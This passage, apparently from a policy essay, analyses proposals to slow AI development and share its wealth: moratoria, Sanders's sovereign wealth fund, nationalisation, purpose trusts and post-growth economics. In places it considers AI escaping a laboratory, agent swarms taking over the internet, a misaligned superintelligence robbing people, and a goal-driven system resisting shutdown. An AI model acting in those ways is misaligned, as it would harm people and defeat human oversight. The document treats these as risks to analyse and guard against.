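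"Regulating Transformative Technologies" finds that adoption should start slowly and speed up if no disaster occurs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful and, if it is, a 50% chance each year that the harm becomes obvious. After one year without obvious harm, the chance that it is harmful falls to 11%, and after two to 6%, so wider use becomes reasonable. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage.

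The case for waiting is weaker if the damage is small or easy to reverse. The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2025 that adopting a technology sooner can be better if people learn about its harms only by using it, because delay then also delays the discovery of problems. Learning through use works for a flawed hiring program, but not for a system whose first serious failure would be too catastrophic to recover from. Slow adoption also would not help if a system escaped from the laboratory before anyone adopted it.

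Acemoglu signed the Statement on Superintelligence but is fairly cautious in his near-term forecasts for AI. In July 2026 he told *AI & Tech Brief* that AI could do about 10% of jobs within ten years, and he called Amodei's much higher forecast for entry-level jobs unrealistic (Guggenheim, 2026).

### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

By September 2026, people at the leading companies were also calling for a slowdown. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for slower development on 12 September and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman and Elon Musk soon said they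 agreed.

Amodei wanted the American government to help companies coordinate, and then to seek agreements with rivals such as China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three possible agreements, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, agree to test models before release, or set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War limits on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other.

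President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*) thought major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

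Trump's argument is sound against an American slowdown that China ignores but much weaker against a joint one, which the president would have to negotiate. Without him, companies can only delay briefly on their own, as in the pause of six weeks or more that Anthropic announced in November. On Gan's assumptions, even if a company used all its compute for safety research for six weeks, its later models would be only a little over a quarter less dangerous.

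### A moratorium on data centres

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a statement from Sanders's office, calls it a "reasonable pause" in AI development to keep humanity safe.

The U.S. Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading any data centre used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI. The Energy Department could inspect sites and demand documents. The Commerce Department would block exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad.

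The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly lifted it and met a long list of conditions. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. They would also have to stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let nearby communities refuse them.

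This would slow development rather than halt it, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. Even if the amount of hardware stopped growing, better algorithms would still triple effective compute each year, by Genewein and colleagues' estimate. Companies could also move chips from serving customers to training.

The bill calls for more economic change than most proposals for a halt. Scher and colleagues would leave AI companies private and let them keep selling their existing products. The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't mention ownership. Krueger blames much of the danger on competition, but he proposes removing hardware rather than changing the economic system. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez make the sharing of AI wealth a condition for resuming construction, though they leave a later law to decide how to share it.

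In March, the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Support has grown since then. New York has passed its own moratorium and fourteen other states have considered restrictions, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. In November, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), but party moderates such as Josh Gottheimer have argued that the country must keep building to stay ahead of China.

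The Republican senator Josh Hawley also wants a moratorium. But Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes local opposition that is mostly about electricity bills, pollution and noise. Hawley has co-sponsored another bill that would make data centres supply their own power. Passing only that bill could satisfy many of the moratorium's supporters without doing much to slow the development of superintelligence.

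## Public ownership and sharing of AI wealth

The data centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March would leave it to a later law to decide how the public shares in AI companies' wealth. In June Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public half of each company. The bill aims both to share the profits from AI and to control what AI companies do, but a government can pursue either aim without the other. It could own shares without votes, which pay dividends but give it no power to stop a dangerous project, or a "golden share", which carries a veto but almost no claim on profits.

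### Who would pay, and how

The US Senate text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) covers companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the hardware inside them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust the training threshold every year as training became more efficient. The bill would apply to chipmakers and robot manufacturers as well as AI laboratories, but not to a laboratory that sold almost nothing while it worked on superintelligence, however capable its models were.

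Each company would pay a 50% tax in stock by issuing new shares to a public fund until the fund held half of each class of stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and someone who had owned 10% of it would then own 5%. The company would lose no cash. Calling the transfer a tax probably has a legal purpose, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Courts might still ask whether a levy on half a company is really a tax.

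Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. If a company worth $100 billion sold new shares for $10 billion, it would then be worth $110 billion, and the fund's half would grow from $50 billion to $55 billion. The buyers would insist on shares worth the $10 billion they paid, so the older private shareholders would be left with $45 billion. Every dollar raised would cost them 50 cents. This would discourage companies from selling shares to pay for larger training runs, though a company that could buy chips out of its own revenue would be little affected.

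A company like Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else, so that the public would own half of the AI business and none of the rest. That is very fast compared with the breakup of the telephone company AT&T, which took two years after the company agreed to it.

### What half the votes could stop

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would nominate the commission's members from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the directors it appointed could put these goals ahead of profit without being liable to other shareholders.

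Because the fund would get half of every class of stock, founders couldn't keep control through special shares with extra votes. The same rule might weaken a safety arrangement at Anthropic, because the bill, read literally, would also give the fund half of the special class of stock the company created for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. That stock lets the trustees elect some of the directors, eventually three out of five, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

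Sanders told reporters that the bill would let Americans prevent AI developments that harm them, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Holding half the board seats would give the fund only part of that power. Because a tied vote normally fails, its directors could block anything that needed the board's approval, such as a huge data centre, but they couldn't dismiss a reckless chief executive or adopt a new safety rule without at least one private director's vote. Executives also usually decide when to start a training run or release a model. The fund could veto those decisions only if the company's rules required board approval for them, and changing the rules would also take a majority.

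The bill also forbids the commission to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. In *An End to AI Competition*, American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the fund's directors have the same goals at every company. The ban itself is a bigger problem for anyone worried about a race, because an owner of half of every leading American laboratory could get them all to slow down together, which the companies can't agree to among themselves without antitrust risk. The bill would make the commission such an owner but forbid it to coordinate a slowdown. An exception for safety would fix this.

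### Where the thousand dollars would come from

According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's valuations, and a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million residents.

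The payouts would be hard to fund. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many of them don't make a profit. If they paid dividends of 1% of their value instead of 5%, each resident would get about $205.

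The $7 trillion is uncertain too. Investors set those prices expecting the companies to pursue profit, and would probably pay less if directors could put other goals first. The payments could also vary a lot from year to year. Alaska's oil-funded dividend, which the bill cites as a precedent, fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

### Taxing capital or owning it

A government that wanted only revenue could raise taxes on capital. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that taxing profits already gives the government an implicit stake in every business, but they think owning shares could have some advantages.

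Companies can avoid taxes more easily than they can avoid paying shareholders. A company that moves profits abroad to cut its tax bill does so to leave more for its shareholders, so a government that owned shares would get part of the gain. Public ownership might also last longer than a tax, because a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax, while giving up shares would meet larger political and legal obstacles. People may also see dividends as income they have earned rather than a handout.

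How long the arrangement lasts matters most in the economists' most disruptive scenario, in which productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than officially projected, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Those owners would presumably gain political power and could use it to get their taxes cut. Dynan and colleagues therefore see a case for modest public purchases of shares now, or for a law that would start the purchases automatically if capital's share of national income passed a set level.

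If a government borrowed money to buy shares in AI companies, taxpayers would be left with the debt if prices fell. Collecting the shares as a tax avoids the debt but requires a definition of an AI company. The government must also decide whether its fund will vote its shares. A passive fund gives officials fewer chances to meddle or enrich themselves, though later governments might loosen its rules.

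These arguments concern only money, since Dynan and colleagues leave regulation aside. They support a passive fund that owns a bit of everything at least as well as they support Sanders's fund. If hospitals, banks and manufacturers make most of the profits from using AI, a fund that holds only the shares of AI suppliers will miss those profits.

### What the companies have offered

AI companies have proposed their own ways to share the wealth, mostly without sharing control. Roll Call reports that OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In a June policy essay, Amodei relied more on taxes. He wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, the government could tax the relevant companies or raise the capital gains tax to pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to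 everyone. It could also give each person an investment account.

Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, reports that Altman has gone further and suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their equity. Even if this covered every company that Sanders would tax, a 5% annual payout would come to only about $100 per person. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that senior officials held preliminary talks with AI executives about voluntary transfers of shares. President Trump said the public could become "a partner with the companies" and would like AI better as a result.

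A government stake might be a good deal for the companies. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become profitable. A stake also creates a conflict of interest for the officials who regulate the companies, a concern Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. A 5% stake is worse for safety than no stake, because the government could block almost nothing with 5% of the votes but would have a new reason to keep share prices high.

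In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a different kind of promise. A company that signed it would commit to giving away part of any profits so large that only transformative AI could produce them. Suppose the clause took 20% of profits above a threshold of 1% of world output, which is roughly $1.2 trillion a year. A company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing, while one that earned $2 trillion would give away $160 billion. The money could go to people anywhere, whereas Sanders's fund would pay only Americans.

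Signing such a clause costs a company little today because no company is anywhere near the threshold, so signatures should be easy to get. But a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying, and the clause wouldn't help people who lost their jobs before any single company grew that rich.

### Taking the companies over

People call nationalisation "soft" when the government takes a stake in a company or a share of its profits, and "hard" when it takes over the company outright. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for hard nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), where he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says a few oligarchs can't be left in charge of it. When some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get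 nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

That law lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, but it doesn't clearly allow him to confiscate a company. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Even if Congress authorized a seizure, the government would have to pay compensation. Buying every company covered by Sanders's bill would cost about $14 trillion by his office's valuation, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year.

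A crash would make AI companies cheaper to buy. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should own it afterwards. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) would turn the companies' research and product teams into something like national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and run their computers as a public utility.

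Their plan would also change the laboratories' purpose. Staff would work on making AI useful instead of trying to build AGI, and the country would no longer pay for rival training runs that produce much the same model. This connects ownership to safety more directly than Sanders's bill does, because a laboratory that doesn't need to impress investors can stop racing to build AGI. But the plan begins with AI companies failing in the market, whereas the Associated Press called Anthropic's share offering in November the biggest ever. A company that went bankrupt because its AI was disappointing would also probably not be close to building superintelligence.

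A national takeover would also leave countries racing each other to build advanced AI. Some people therefore want an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that its member states fund together. Governments would pool their chips and researchers and share the results, so no member would need to fear that another was about to win. But CERN has no commercial rivals because colliding particles isn't profitable. A joint AI laboratory would have to compete with companies and armies unless its members also banned similar work elsewhere, and enforcing that ban would require nearly the same inspections as a moratorium. CERN also publishes its findings, but publishing methods for building dangerous AI systems would be reckless.

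### Purpose trusts

Some socialists distrust a large government stake in AI companies. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* says it is reasonable to doubt that such a stake would produce good results, given the state of American democracy and the political power of the very rich. It argues for purpose trusts instead, whose trustees manage property to achieve a stated purpose rather than to enrich beneficiaries. Several trusts with different purposes could own different AI companies, so no president could control them all.

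Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, but it chooses directors and leaves the profits to investors. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes how OpenAI's original nonprofit kept control of a new profit-making arm and capped what investors could earn. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. Anthropic still has its trust, but the company dropped its unilateral promise to pause anyway. If several trusts each owned a laboratory, each could have an admirable purpose and still be under pressure to keep up with the others. Cooperatives, which some post-growth economists favour, would face the same pressure.

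### The case against government stakes

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both soft and hard nationalisation. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that officials would decide which companies and technical approaches succeeded, and that companies would work to please them instead of competing. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated American airlines' routes and prices for decades. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to reform it, concluded that it protected existing airlines so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it.

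Public ownership could slow the AI industry by reducing competition. People who fear a race to superintelligence may not mind, but the slowdown is more of a problem for people who want the public to share in AI profits, because a stagnant industry would pay low dividends.

Thierer and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also worry about speech. Sacks warns of a "corporate-government fusion" and says that a government that controlled AI could rewrite history, spy on everyone, and make people's benefits depend on approved behaviour. Thierer gives the example of the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war.

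Those broadcasters are private companies, so the example also shows that a government can bully the media without owning any of it. A government stake would still make the bullying easier to hide, because a director appointed by the government can ask for a change in private, while a regulator's order leaves a document that a company can challenge in court.

Sanders's bill has some protections against this. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, at most four of the seven members could belong to one party, and the president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Members couldn't own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after they left. However, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would supply all the lists of nominees, so when one party held the presidency and both chambers, its leaders would choose every nominee.

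Supporters reply that fewer than a dozen people now decide the future of AI and that no voter can remove them. This is a good argument for some kind of public control, but it doesn't show that the public has to own the companies, because a licensing law would also let elected governments overrule those people.

### Would a public owner be more careful?

The Trump administration has already used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to Thierer. A government stake can therefore override managers, but in this case the government used it to keep a plant open, and a politician might be just as reluctant to shut down a profitable AI project.

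In theory, a public owner should take more care than a private one, because the public suffers the harm as well as collecting the profit. Suppose that delaying a model for a year would cut the fund's payout by a fifth, or $70 billion, and would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by 1 in 10,000. The delay would save about 34,000 lives on average, worth around $340 billion at $10 million per life, so the public should accept the delay. Private shareholders would lose as much in dividends but get almost none of the benefit.

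Politicians might not see it that way. Each resident would receive about $205 less that year, and nobody would notice that a catastrophe had been avoided. The government already profits from AI through taxes, but ownership would give it much more to lose. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, it collects $21 of every $100 in profit. If the fund also owned half of the remaining $79, the public's share would rise to about $60.

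Other countries give some idea of how governments behave in this position. Norway, which Sanders's office mentions as a precedent for the fund, has ambitious climate targets but keeps issuing licences to explore for oil. It might have done the same if private companies owned all the oil, so this is weak evidence about the effect of public ownership. Saudi Arabia's AI company HUMAIN belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund and its state-controlled oil company. Blake (2026), in *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN*, reports that the company aims to have 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. An elected government might be more cautious, but HUMAIN shows that a state owner can be as eager to expand as a private investor.

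One remedy is to give the veto to a safety body with no claim on the dividends, and have a separate fund with a wide range of investments pay the public. Sanders's bill only partly separates these roles. Commissioners can't own AI shares, but the fund pays the commission's costs, and financial solvency is one of the commission's goals.

A veto held by a separate safety body would be much like a regulator's power to refuse a licence. Ownership would still provide earlier information than ordinary regulation, because directors can learn about a project long before release, even if the model is meant only for the company's own research. They would need technical staff to understand what they were told.

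*The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously* mentions the problem that changing a misaligned system's owner doesn't make it safe, even if the new owner is a democratic government. Nationalisation might still help indirectly, because economic models of races suggest that rivals with a common owner have less reason to neglect safety.

Sharing the wealth is more useful against the gradual loss of human influence, since people who lost their wages would still have an income. But if the government holds the shares and lives on the dividends, it needs its citizens' work and taxes less, so it has less reason to listen to them. Dynan and colleagues describe an alternative in which the government puts shares into individual accounts. Congress couldn't simply redirect those shares in the next budget. If people could sell at any time, some would sell early and have nothing left when they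 most needed the money, so the accounts would probably need limits on withdrawals.

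## Replacing the growth economy

A government, trust or cooperative that owned an AI laboratory would still have to keep up with rival laboratories, so some economists want to change what companies compete for. Post-growth economics is a group of views holding that economies should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces. Its supporters mostly have wealthy countries in mind. Supporters of degrowth, one of these views, accept a smaller economy and rely on redistribution and sharing to make life in it better.

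### Obedient machines in an unregulated market

Pueyo, who complained that researchers treat superintelligence as a technical problem, proposes a thought experiment in which engineers have solved alignment, technology is about as good as it can get, and governments hardly interfere with markets. Pueyo then asks which firms would come to dominate.

The answer is the firms that grow fastest, even if nobody programmed them to want growth. A firm that puts more money back into its business expands faster than its rivals, and eventually such firms make up most of the economy. Pueyo compares this to natural selection. The money that firms keep to reinvest is their retained earnings, *RE*. For all firms together,

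*RE* = *F* − *w*·*L* − (*i* + *δ*)·*K* − *g*.

- *F* is the value of output, which depends on natural resources, labour, capital and the state of the environment.
- *L* is labour and *w* is wages, so *w*·*L* is the total wage bill.
- *K* is capital, including intelligent machines.
- *i* is the return that firms pay to households on that capital, as dividends and interest.
- *δ* is depreciation, the rate at which capital wears out.
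- *g* is the tax that firms pay to governments, minus anything they get back.

Suppose a group of firms has capital of 100 and produces output worth 100 a year. The firms pay 60 in wages, 20 in dividends and 5 in taxes, and spend 10 on replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves 5 to reinvest. A second group is identical but pays no dividends, so it reinvests 25. If these rates stay constant for ten years, the first group's capital grows to 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, and the second group's to 100 × 1.25¹⁰, or about 931. The second group's share of the combined capital rises from half to 85%.

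### Why even the rich would lose

While other writers on superintelligence expect enormous profits for the owners of capital, Pueyo expects competition to reduce all payments to people, including those owners.

Wages would fall first. Pueyo thinks people might remain cheaper than machines for work that takes little strength or intellect, because human bodies consist of common elements while computers need scarce minerals. But AI would make firms much better at shaping what people want. Pueyo cites evidence that advertising leads people to work longer hours for lower wages, and imagines the trend continuing until people are addicted to both consumption and work, and earn only enough to survive and keep working. If machines became cheaper than people at everything, wages would drop to zero.

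Senior managers would lose their jobs because their work depends most on abilities in which machines would excel. Owners would last a little longer because they are useful as long as they decide where capital should go, but by the middle of the last decade automated systems already accounted for half to two-thirds of US share trading. A firm with no real owner, or one owned by other firms, could keep the money that its competitors paid to households. Governments would compete to attract firms, and taxes would settle at whatever firms were willing to pay for services such as surveillance and policing.

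Pueyo argues that such an economy would not collapse for lack of customers, because firms would buy from one another to expand, and that production would continue without serving any human purpose.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that in an astronomically rich economy even a tiny share of income would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that growth might come mostly from online services while food remained scarce. Someone whose income doubled while the price of food rose tenfold could buy only a fifth as much food. Firms that wanted farmland for other uses could push food prices up further, as biofuel producers have done.

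### Three doubts about reform, and a remedy

A government could try to keep the market and guarantee people a share of the proceeds. Pueyo gives three reasons to doubt that this would work:

- Globalisation has moved power from governments to markets, and this gets harder to reverse as people depend more on computers and firms get better at shaping their preferences.
- Nobody knows how to write a law that prohibits dangerous features in software. Pueyo quotes Stuart Russell, who said so in 2015.
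- People who drew profits from firms far more capable than themselves would be living as parasites. Parasites in nature often die young and survive as a species by reproducing quickly, which people couldn't do.

Pueyo's legal argument is weaker than it was. Legislators still can't specify a safe mind, but they now regulate other things, such as compute, testing and incident reports. The parasite analogy doesn't apply to a tax on every firm. A firm that voluntarily pays its owners falls behind one that doesn't, but if every firm has to pay the same share of its profits to the public, none falls behind. The tax fails if firms can move somewhere that doesn't collect it, so Pueyo's case against reform depends mostly on whether governments can cooperate and enforce their laws.

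Pueyo proposes changing which firms succeed. One tool is the "common good balance sheet", an idea from the Austrian writer Christian Felber. Citizens help choose social and environmental indicators, each firm reports its results, and independent auditors ideally check them. Customers, lenders and public agencies can then favour firms that score well. Pueyo would consider adding an indicator for how dangerous a firm's software is.

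In the earlier example, a firm that paid no dividends could raise its retained earnings from 25 to 35 by cutting wages from 60 to 50. If the bad score cost it sales worth 15, its retained earnings would fall to 20, and the firm that paid better would grow faster. The method works only if buyers care enough to pay for a good score, so Pueyo wants a wider change in values, from competition and unlimited ambition towards altruism and sufficiency. Pueyo hopes the rich will help, since they would lose their position anyway and would live much better under degrowth than under the machines.

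### Growing on other people's money

The equation leaves out money from investors. Suppose the firms that paid dividends of 20 also attracted new investment worth 25% of their capital each year. With the 5 they retained, they would grow by 30% a year and reach about 1,379 after ten years, compared with 931 for firms that paid no dividends. Selection could therefore favour firms that pay dividends if investors supply them with enough capital.

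AI companies depend heavily on outside capital. On 18 November, Anthropic priced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, extra shares for the banks and a private sale to seven technology companies had brought the total to $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of the year was $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which cites the company's filing with the American securities regulator. Even Google, which has large profits, planned to raise $80 billion for AI, Axios reported in June (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

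Pueyo's argument still partly holds. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic will not pay dividends soon. Anthropic is therefore already like the firms in the example that keep everything, yet its early investors have become rich from the rise in its share price. The equation counts dividends and interest but not such gains. Other companies provided $26 billion of the money, and any dividends they receive will cancel out when Pueyo adds up all firms.

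But investors buy shares because they expect firms to pay shareholders eventually. A firm that announced it would never do so would struggle to raise $81 billion. Shareholders would lose only if firms stopped honouring their claims once they no longer needed new money. Whether firms could do that depends on company law and on who controls the boards.

Economic theory gives Pueyo mixed support. Blume and Easley built a model in which retained earnings determine how large each firm can be, and found that under reasonable conditions only firms that maximise profit survive. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled firms that have fluctuating earnings and compete for investors. In their model, an entrepreneur who maximises the expected value of dividends is certain to fail eventually, because the payouts leave too little reserve to survive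 a long run of bad luck. This is close to Pueyo's prediction. However, Dutta and Radner also find that many kinds of firm that pay their owners more sparingly make a positive expected profit, attract investors and have a chance of surviving forever.

Large firms with few rivals may not follow either pattern. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* points out that a firm with market power can sacrifice some of its own profit in a way that hurts its competitors more. An AI company could do this by selling access to its models below cost. The firms that survive may then be the most aggressive rather than the most profitable.

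There is also some evidence from real firms. *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* (Coad, 2007) followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Higher profits led to faster growth in sales and employment, but slower growth in value added (the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys). Selection for profit seems real but much less reliable than in Pueyo's thought experiment. Superintelligent managers might make it more reliable, though no data exist yet to test this.

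### The economic alignment problem

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) turns Pueyo's concern into a policy programme. It argues that AI built within an economy that isn't aligned with human wellbeing and environmental sustainability is unlikely to be aligned with them either. O'Neill and colleagues share Pueyo's worry about obedient machines in a harmful market, but they also think the market makes disobedient machines more likely, because companies compete for profit and speed at the expense of safety.

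The central idea of O'Neill and colleagues is satisficing, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any single aim to the extreme. An optimiser told to maximise a town's income might let a factory poison the river. A satisficer would look for a plan that gave everyone enough income, housing and clean water, and would not accept more income as compensation for bad water. For the standards, they use the "Doughnut" devised by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the least that people need, its outer ring marks the most that the planet can bear, and a good economy stays between them.

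Limits on resource use would keep the economy inside the outer ring. Efficiency alone might not, because of the rebound effect, in which people use more of something as it gets cheaper. If new chips halved the electricity needed to answer a question and people then asked three times as many questions, electricity use would rise by half. A cap on data centres' energy or on compute would prevent that increase. Taxes on environmental damage would also discourage it, but less directly.

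The rest of the programme addresses the supposed cause of each problem. If AI replaces workers, the government can guarantee jobs, shorten working hours, and provide a basic income or free public services. Progressive taxes and a maximum income or level of wealth would stop the gains from going mainly to the richest. Companies race because they want profit and market share, so the core laboratories should become not-for-profit organisations under collective ownership, or else national or international institutions.

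O'Neill and colleagues also want to govern AI as a commons, a shared resource whose users have a say in the rules. They favour many overlapping decision-making bodies over a single world authority, and would involve citizens' assemblies as well as experts. They intend this to address both undemocratic decisions and rich countries' control over AI. To address misalignment itself, they would change the economy's goals, replace optimising with satisficing (seeking a good enough result), and develop tool AI before agentic AI. Tool AI is specialised software that people use to solve a problem, such as predicting a protein's shape, while agentic AI makes decisions and acts on people's behalf.

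O'Neill and colleagues include a job guarantee twice in the programme because they think a basic income could leave people without a purpose. They compared 417 occupations and found that in 2013 the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying. This relationship weakened or even reversed when they used estimates from 2023, which account for language models. AI now threatens the work of teachers and therapists, among others. Under the guarantee, the government would use the gains from AI to pay for work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support and restoring damaged land.

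Governments could adopt much of this without giving up economic growth. A government can cap the electricity that data centres use, restrict autonomous agents or guarantee jobs and still aim for a larger GDP. These measures therefore need to be assessed separately from the claim that the growth economy is the source of the danger.

### GDP growth is not a training objective

O'Neill and colleagues write that developing AGI in a growth economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". Taken literally, this is wrong. A developer trains a language model to predict text, then rewards it for behaviour such as solving a programming problem or giving an answer that people rate highly. Neither step involves a country's GDP target. A laboratory in a country that had abandoned growth could use the same training methods and get a system with the same unintended goals.

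Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* distinguishes direct alignment, where an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, where its actions are also good for everyone else. A trading program that does what its operator wants but ruins other people's pensions is only directly aligned. Post-growth economics is mainly about social alignment. It could change what operators ask for, but it doesn't explain how to make a system do what they ask.

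The economy does influence training indirectly. Companies train agents to write software because customers will pay for it, and they may cut testing short to release a product before a rival does. This version of O'Neill and colleagues' claim is more plausible, but it concerns companies' incentives rather than the national goal, and a government could change either without affecting the other. For example, if an AI industry that made up 2% of an economy doubled in a year while everything else shrank by 2%, the economy as a whole would barely grow.

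Satisficing would help with some failures of optimisation, because a system that has done enough has less reason to seize more resources. But a system told to make at least 100 paperclips could still build thousands more in case it had miscounted, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off before it was sure. O'Neill and colleagues say it is harder to imagine a disaster from an AI told to bring humanity into the Doughnut than from one told to maximise GDP. That may be true, but unless the goal were specified carefully, an AI could meet everyone's needs within environmental limits by drastically reducing the population.

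The proposal for not-for-profit laboratories conflicts with Pueyo's thought experiment, in which the firms that defeat all the others are technically nonprofits and can reinvest more because they pay no dividends. A not-for-profit laboratory that put its whole surplus into larger training runs would behave like the group that reached 931 in the example. Converting a laboratory to not-for-profit status would therefore make AI development safer only if its new rules also limited how it spent its surplus.

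Caution about agents is also hard to reconcile with O'Neill and colleagues' hopes for AGI. They suggest it might understand human needs better than today's institutions and help societies distribute goods by need instead of price. People would still choose among the options by democratic vote. But if the system wrote all the options and nobody could check its calculations for an entire economy, the vote would give people less control than it appeared to. Planning an economy this way could cause the gradual loss of human influence that the programme is partly meant to prevent.

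### A less bleak model of competing superintelligences

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) makes more pessimistic assumptions than Pueyo but reaches a milder conclusion. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumes a misaligned superintelligent system that gives no weight to human welfare and seeks resources. In his example, it makes paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. If a government can credibly punish theft, the system buys the zinc. The interesting cases are those where no government is strong enough to enforce this.

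If several such systems control different territories, people can leave one that robs them. The system can steal everything at once, gaining *S* this year and only *s* in each later year, because people have fled. Or it can "skim", taking a smaller amount *T* every year and leaving people enough to make them stay. Let *d* be what a unit of zinc next year is worth to the system compared with a unit now. It does better by skimming whenever

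*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose stealing brings in 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, while skimming brings in 30 every year. The system skims if *d* is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. When *d* is 0.9, skimming forever is worth 300 and stealing is worth 190. Thompson thinks a superintelligent system would probably be patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

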